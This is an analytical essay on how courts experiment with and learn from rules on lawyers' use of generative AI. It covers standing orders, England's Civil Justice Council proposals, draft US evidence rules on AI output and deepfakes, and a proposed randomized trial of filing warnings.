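Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) that governments will experiment less than they should. A government that tries something new risks failure, while others can copy a success without taking that risk, so each would rather let another go first.

Suppose 100 courts are considering a certificate that would take the people at each court 100 hours a year (the numbers here are invented). It is equally likely to save 140 hours of checking a year or none, and testing it at one court for a year would show which.

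| Expected hours gained | Trial year | Year after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court that runs the trial | −30 | +20 | −10 |
| Each court that waits | 0 | +20 | +20 |

In the trial year, the court expects to save 70 hours and spend 100. It then keeps the certificate only if the certificate worked, which gives it an even chance of gaining 40 hours. On average the court loses 10 hours, so no court would run the trial for its own benefit, although the 100 courts together would gain 1,970 hours.

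Judges have tried AI orders more readily than this argument predicts. An order takes an afternoon to write, filers do most of the work of complying with it, and federal judges never face re-election. The argument applies much better to measuring results. An audit of several thousand filings would be expensive for the court that paid for it, and every other court could read the findings for free. This may be why there are hundreds of AI-use rules but apparently no published audit comparing courts that have such a rule with courts that don't.

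*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, 2015) models another problem, which is that governments may choose experiments that teach others little. In the model, districts with different tastes each choose a policy and decide whether to experiment with it. If a district tries something its neighbour would also like, the neighbour can skip its own experiment and wait for the result. The district would rather have the neighbour experiment too, so it picks a policy further from the neighbour's taste, which makes waiting less attractive. The policies end up too far apart, and each district learns less from the other than it could have.

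Callander and Harstad's remedy is to let the districts experiment first and then have the central government impose a single policy. This gives each district a reason to try something the others could accept, because its policy might become the national one.

Judges have accidentally worded AI orders in ways that put colleagues off copying them, though a judge is unlikely to do so deliberately. Baylson's order covers any use of AI and Scott's applies only to AI help with citations, so even a good study of one would be a poor guide to the other.

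### What governments copy

American states copied successful states in at least one programme. Congress created the Children's Health Insurance Program in 1997 and left much of the design to the states. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) compared pairs of states from 1998 to 2001 to see whether one had changed its programme to be more like the other's. States were more likely to copy a state that had reduced the share of poor children without insurance. They also tended to copy states that resembled them, for example in politics.

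This is fairly good evidence of learning, but if every state were expanding coverage anyway, the later ones would seem to be copying the earlier ones even if they weren't. The states Volden studied also had regular estimates of how many poor children were uninsured. No court has a comparable figure for fabricated citations, so a judge who wants to copy the most successful AI order can't tell which one it is.

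A broader study gives less support to Brandeis. Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim (2022), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, followed more than 700 state policies from the 1950s onwards. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had it. Since then, it has been whether politically similar states have it, a change they attribute largely to party control. States may still be learning from each other, since a state can reasonably learn most from others that share its aims, but a policy that clearly works should also attract some politically different states. The finding probably matters more for governors' DeepSeek bans than for judges' certificates, which don't obviously divide the parties.

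Officials who do look at results can still draw the wrong lesson. Shaoda Wang and David Yang's *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021) covers more than 600 policy trials that the central government had started since 1980. More than 80% took place in localities more economically developed than average. Local politicians also put extra resources into making the trials succeed, and could not repeat that effort when the policies went national. The central government did not fully allow for either bias, so it expected too much of the policies it extended nationwide.

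A court that volunteers to test an AI-use rule could mislead others in the same way. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a certificate prevents 40% of bad filings by lawyers and 10% of those by self-represented litigants. At a commercial court where lawyers produce 90% of the bad filings, it would prevent 37% of the total. In American courts as a whole, lawyers account for about 40% of the recorded cases, so the certificate would prevent about 22%.

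### Judges who revised or withdrew their orders

Judge Starr changed his certificate before issuing it because of the news about *Mata*, not because of any other court's results. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Reflect on GenAI Use One Year After ChatGPT's Debut* (2023) reports that he was already drafting it when the news broke. A conference for judges in the Fifth Circuit had alerted him to bias and invented facts in AI output. He realised from *Mata* that his draft would let people check ChatGPT's work with ChatGPT, so he required them to use traditional databases.

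Judge Vaden's experience shows how little a judge may learn from issuing an order. In November 2023, more than five months after his order, he told Bloomberg Law that nobody had filed a notice of AI use, but that he believed lawyers were complying. The lack of notices could equally have meant that lawyers used AI and ignored the order, as most AI users apparently did at Canada's Federal Court. Judges, lawyers and elected officials thanked Vaden privately, which is evidence that people welcomed the order but not that it worked.

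Judge Fuentes comes closest to Brandeis's picture. He withdrew his disclosure order almost a year after issuing it, having found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, Law360 reported. A judge can tell from experience that disclosures are a nuisance, but can learn much less that way about whether they are necessary. At the average recorded rate since *Mata*, about 0.2% of federal cases, a judge with 450 new cases a year would expect roughly one with a fabricated citation even without an order, so a year with none is weak evidence about whether an order is needed.

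Researchers could still use the withdrawal to test whether disclosure prevents errors. Judge Cole, in the same district, issued a disclosure order modelled on Baylson's. If Cole's order stayed in force and disclosure had been preventing errors, the withdrawal should have been followed by a rise in errors in filings to Fuentes relative to filings to Cole. Two judges are too few to be conclusive, but a study could combine them with other judges who dropped an order and colleagues who kept theirs.

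Later adopters may never see this evidence. Judges who withdraw an order often remove it from the court's website, so someone looking for a model finds mostly orders that judges still support. Refusals to adopt a rule are easier to notice. Several law professors told Law360 they hoped the Fifth Circuit's decision not to adopt a certificate would influence other courts. A court that followed it would be relying on the Fifth Circuit's judgment, because the refusal had produced no results to learn from.

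### England's Civil Justice Council

England and Wales were better placed to learn because they considered court rules on AI after many other places had adopted them. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report of February 2026, came from a working group of judges, lawyers and academics. The group took what it called a "very brief look" at other countries. It described the New South Wales practice note and Singapore's guidance, which lets a court ask people to declare that they followed the rules. It also quoted two American rules, including one by Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of Philadelphia, who asks filers which tool they used, how they used it, and for which passages.

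The group found no international consensus and decided that a full review would be a poor use of its limited resources. Its brief survey described what the rules required but gave no figures on compliance or errors. Canada appears only in a list of countries with guidance, although the chief justice of its Federal Court had already revealed how few people declared AI use.

The table compares the interim proposals with the final report of October 2026, as described in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) and Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

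| Document | Interim proposal | Final recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of case and written arguments | No declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | No general declaration |
| Witness statements | For trial statements, the lawyer declares that AI did not generate or reword the content | Witnesses of fact declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
| Expert reports | The expert explains any use of AI and names the tools | The expert declares AI that generated or influenced the substance, in enough detail for others to test the evidence |
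| Documents by self-represented litigants | Outside the group's remit | The council should consider guidance urgently |

The group gave several reasons for not requiring a declaration with lawyers' own documents. Lawyers already have professional duties, so the court mainly needs to know who is responsible for a document. A declaration would raise the question of which uses count, and AI is becoming so common in legal software that it may soon be hard to say when a lawyer has used it. Judges might also have to spend time on disputes about the declaration.

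Under English rules, witnesses should give evidence in their own words as far as practicable. A chatbot can damage that evidence without inventing anything, for example by turning "I think the light was red" into "the light was red". For experts, the aim is to let the other side test the evidence, so they may use AI if they explain how they used it.

These are good reasons, but they are based on what each kind of document is for, and hardly at all on what happened under other courts' rules. The interim report's main figure is from a survey by the training company Bond Solon, in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses had used AI in that role. It also cites *Kohls v. Ellison*, an American case in which an expert used AI to draft a report and accidentally submitted misinformation. Neither the survey nor the case shows whether a declaration helps.

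The interim proposal on witnesses seems to borrow from New South Wales. It would have had lawyers declare that AI had not been used for "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. SC Gen 23 uses the same verbs in the same order, and the group had read it. So the group probably copied the wording of a rule whose effects nobody had measured. It also rejected a general declaration about AI use, and there was at least some evidence against that kind of declaration.

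Lawyers disagreed about the proposal. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers warned of extra cost, delay and "satellite litigation" (side disputes about the declaration), according to Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*. Others feared that AI would reshape or embellish evidence. Local Government Lawyer reported that, after the consultation, the group was still considering whether disclosure would help or merely complicate matters.

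The final report partly meets the objection by focusing on what AI did to the statement rather than which tool the witness used. Carolino (2026) notes in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the declaration would not rule out any particular tool. But the word "influenced" could still cause disputes. If a chatbot asks a witness twenty questions and the witness writes the answers unaided, the chatbot has influenced what the statement covers even though every word is the witness's own.

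None of the 15 recommendations is binding yet. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would first have to write a practice direction and amend the rules on experts. In November, a judge had already told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026).

### The stalled American rules on AI evidence

National rulemaking on AI in the American federal courts has stalled, but it concerns evidence at trial, not how lawyers write their filings. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out two drafts.

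Draft Rule 707 covers AI output that a party offers without an expert. For example, a witness might run a facial recognition program and report a match without knowing how the program works. A human expert who gave the same opinion would have to show that it rested on sufficient data and reliable methods. The draft applies those standards to the program and ordinarily requires an expert to explain it.

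Draft Rule 901(c) covers deepfakes, meaning fabricated images, recordings or documents made with generative AI. A party who alleges that an item is a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is fake. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely authentic than not, which is a higher standard than usual.

Neither draft would require lawyers to check citations or disclose that ChatGPT wrote a brief, so adopting either one would not change trial judges' certificates and disclosure orders.

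The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. It held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). A few commenters saw no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already offer AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. On May 7, 2026, the committee revised the draft and put off a decision until it had heard from technologists and lawyers. The revised text would need a new round of comments, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it could not take effect for more than three years.

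LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October on whether either rule is necessary. The headline of Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* suggests opposition remained strong.

The committee did collect evidence on deepfakes. Only 15 judges who answered a Federal Judicial Center survey had dealt with them. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that the survey covered nearly 1,000 judges, so the share was about 1.5%. The low number was one of the committee's reasons for waiting. But judges can report only the deepfakes that somebody suspected. IBTimes UK (2026) also notes, in *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence*, that courts have reported few cases. If courts do lack a reliable way to spot deepfakes,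 the low number could mean that deepfakes are rare or that they are convincing enough to go unnoticed.

The committee plans to finish the text of Rule 901(c) and keep it ready in case courts need it. This is a sensible way to reduce the risk of waiting, but the committee has not said how many cases would lead it to act. Repeating the survey every year would help, as would testing whether judges can recognise deepfakes made by researchers.

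Ontario may supply some of the missing experience. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026). Wilbur expected the text in November. The American committee could then wait and learn from Ontario without trying out rules itself, as Rose-Ackerman predicted governments would. But someone in Ontario would have to record how often parties challenge evidence, how judges rule, and what the disputes cost.

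### Uniform rules or more variation

Paul Grimm, a former federal judge who argued with co-authors that Rule 11 already covers invented cases, prefers district-wide rules to individual orders. Courts publish such rules in draft, so lawyers can point out mistakes before the rules take effect. Judge Rodriguez, for example, had found that several orders confused generative AI with AI in general. Katherine Forrest, another former federal judge, was less worried about individual orders and told Bloomberg Law that lawyers are used to dealing with "a whole host of standing orders".

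A rough calculation supports Forrest. If two lawyers in each case spent ten minutes finding and reading the judge's AI order, that would add 20 minutes of work per case, a tiny part of what most federal lawsuits require. Lawyers have to read the judge's other orders anyway, so the added time is probably less. The calculation leaves out mistakes, which may matter more, since a self-represented litigant who misses an order could lose a filing.

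A court can also avoid variation by having no special rule. The federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, does not plan to issue standing orders on AI and will rely on sanctions against lawyers who cite invented cases, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Even a small burden from differing rules is not justified if nobody learns from the differences, and so far hardly anyone has. The current rules are also hard to compare, because judges use different definitions, change several requirements at once and seldom record compliance. Courts would learn more from two or three standard versions of a rule, with the same definition of AI and a fixed end date, than from hundreds of individual orders. They could then adopt the best version everywhere, much as Callander and Harstad propose.

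Studies of these rules also need to be fast, because AI models change quickly. Starr expected his order to become outdated. A study that takes five years may accurately estimate how a certificate affected people, but only people using models that no longer exist. Courts could get an answer sooner by deliberately assigning different versions of a rule.

### Randomising a rule in an e-filing system

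In *Randomizing Law* (2011), Michael Abramowicz, Ian Ayres and Yair Listokin argued that governments should test laws much as researchers test medicines, by randomly assigning people or firms to different rules. Assigning AI-use rules this way would make it unlikely that stricter judges, careful law firms or courts with a recent scandal were concentrated in one group.

Many people would find it unfair for a lottery to subject similar litigants to different rules. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that everyone has the same chance of getting each rule, and that the law already treats similar people differently depending on where they live. This reply is especially convincing for AI orders, because in Philadelphia a filer may already have to disclose AI use if the case is assigned to Baylson, but need only follow the existing rules if it is assigned to Hodge. A randomized trial would also produce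 a record of the results.

The reply is weaker when one version of a rule could make somebody lose their case, so a court should not randomise bans or penalties. It could safely randomise what people see when they file a brief, while everyone keeps the same duty to cite real cases.

| Group | What the filer sees before submitting a brief |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | The usual screen |
| Warning | A notice that AI tools invent cases and quotations, with a link to a free legal database |
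| Certificate | The same notice, and a statement to sign that a person has opened every cited case and checked every quotation |

Comparing the warning group with the ordinary group would show whether information helps. Comparing the certificate group with the warning group would show whether a signature adds anything, the main point in dispute between supporters and critics of certification rules.

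The system should assign a version to each law firm as a whole, because colleagues talk to each other, and to self-represented litigants one by one. Each firm or litigant would keep the same version for a year. Many people without lawyers file on paper, so clerks would need printed versions and a random list of which to hand out. The signed certificate should stay in the filing system instead of appearing on the brief. Otherwise judges and opponents might check the certificate group's citations more or less carefully than the others'.

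At the end of the year, auditors would pick one brief at random from each firm and each self-represented litigant. Software could look up every cited case, and people who did not know the filer's group could check the quotations. If they found a fabricated citation in a pending case, they would record it and then tell the judge, whichever group it came from. The court should also count how many people in each group started to file a brief but gave up.

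Suppose 2% of briefs in the ordinary group contain a fabricated citation (the rate is invented). The trial would need about 2,300 briefs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%. If the warning alone achieved that fall, detecting a further fall to 0.5% from the signature would take about 4,700 briefs per group. Lawyers and self-represented litigants need separate samples of that size, since the certificate may work for one and not the other. With three groups for each, the trial would need about 28,000 briefs, which is too many for most single courts but possible for a large state's filing system.

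Before the trial starts, the court should publish the result that would justify keeping the certificate. The court might require that the certificate lead to clearly fewer bad briefs than the warning, with no more filings abandoned by people without lawyers than under the warning. If the certificate does no better than the warning, the court should adopt the warning, which is less work for everyone.
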